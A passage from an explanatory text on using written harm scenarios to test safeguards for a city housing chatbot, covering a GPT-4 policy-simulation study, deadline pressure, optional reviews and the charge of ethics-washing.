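Scenarios can also help a team choose between safeguards before it builds any. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) applied this approach to the AI Act's transparency rules, which include a requirement that companies label certain AI-generated content. The researchers had GPT-4 write stories about harms from AI in the media, then write versions of the same stories in which the rules were in force. They asked 234 people to rate the stories for severity, plausibility, the scale of the harm and how far it fell on vulnerable groups.

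Readers judged that the rules would reduce some harms, such as those to people's work and well-being, but would do little for social cohesion or security. Judging each kind of harm separately is more useful than giving a single opinion on whether transparency is good.

The city could do the same with a proposed safeguard, such as adding an application form and a caseworker's phone number to every "no". In the cleaner's second story, she gets the wrong answer, rings the number on her day off, and applies. The tenant's second story is identical to his first, because he never gets through the chat and so never receives a "no" with the number on it. Writing the pair takes ten minutes and shows that the city also has to put the number elsewhere, such as on the letters it already sends to tenants.

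These comparisons measure what readers expect a safeguard to do, not what it actually does. The writer can also make any safeguard succeed by having the person in the story use it. A language model that has just read a description of the safeguard may be especially likely to write an ending in which it works. One precaution is to ask a sceptic to write the second story and let the harm happen anyway if it plausibly could. For example, the sceptic might have the cleaner ring at seven in the evening and reach a recording. If nobody can find a believable way for the harm to still happen, the safeguard is worth building and testing with real residents.

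### Deadlines, optional reviews and ethics-washing

The cleaner's test takes six weeks, and the drawbacks of that delay are definite. The supplier's contract has a delivery date, the finance director has counted on giving up the office lease, and the product manager has promised the council a spring launch. The test keeps some families from losing their aid, but nobody will ever know which ones. Managers will have to explain a delay, but if they launch on time, they may have moved to another job before the first eviction.

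Optional reviews make this worse. The teams with the most to hide or the tightest deadlines have the strongest reasons to skip them, so reviewers mostly see products that were already fairly safe. The simplest remedy is to block the chatbot's release until the owner of each launch condition has signed it off. An owner could still sign without reading, but would have to do so under their own name.

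Companies also face some outside pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing the company's broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. Grades like these may embarrass a company into testing more, but they are less likely to affect a city's housing office, which has no competitors and isn't ranked.

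Critics call it ethics-washing when an organisation holds workshops and publishes principles mainly to look responsible or to avoid regulation. Scenario exercises are open to this charge because they cost little, make good publicity, and don't commit a company to changing anything. The critics are right that a workshop is no evidence of safety. If the city holds one in March and launches the chatbot unchanged in April, residents have gained nothing, and the press release about the workshop may make them trust the chatbot more than they should.

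One reply to the charge that these reviews are only for show is that some companies do give things up because of them. OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is probably more than a company would do just to look good. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, so the case shows that an internal review can stop a product, but not that it will stop every product it should. Elettra Bietti argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that it is also a mistake to dismiss all ethical work in technology because companies abuse some of it.

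A third reply is that the city can't claim it didn't know about the risk once the tenant's story is in the minutes. This also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against writing such stories down. Rules that require a written assessment partly solve this problem, because failing to produce one then looks worse than recording an awkward story.

The city could check itself for ethics-washing by recording whether each scenario that reached a gate led to a change, passed a test, or was accepted as a risk, and by whom. One chatbot's record would be weak evidence, since a good team may fix most faults before the review. But if the city launches ten systems and no scenario changes or delays any of them, the critics are probably right. Publishing the record would be uncomfortable for the finance director, whose name would appear next to the tenant's story, but it would give the tenants' association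 something specific to ask about at the next council meeting.
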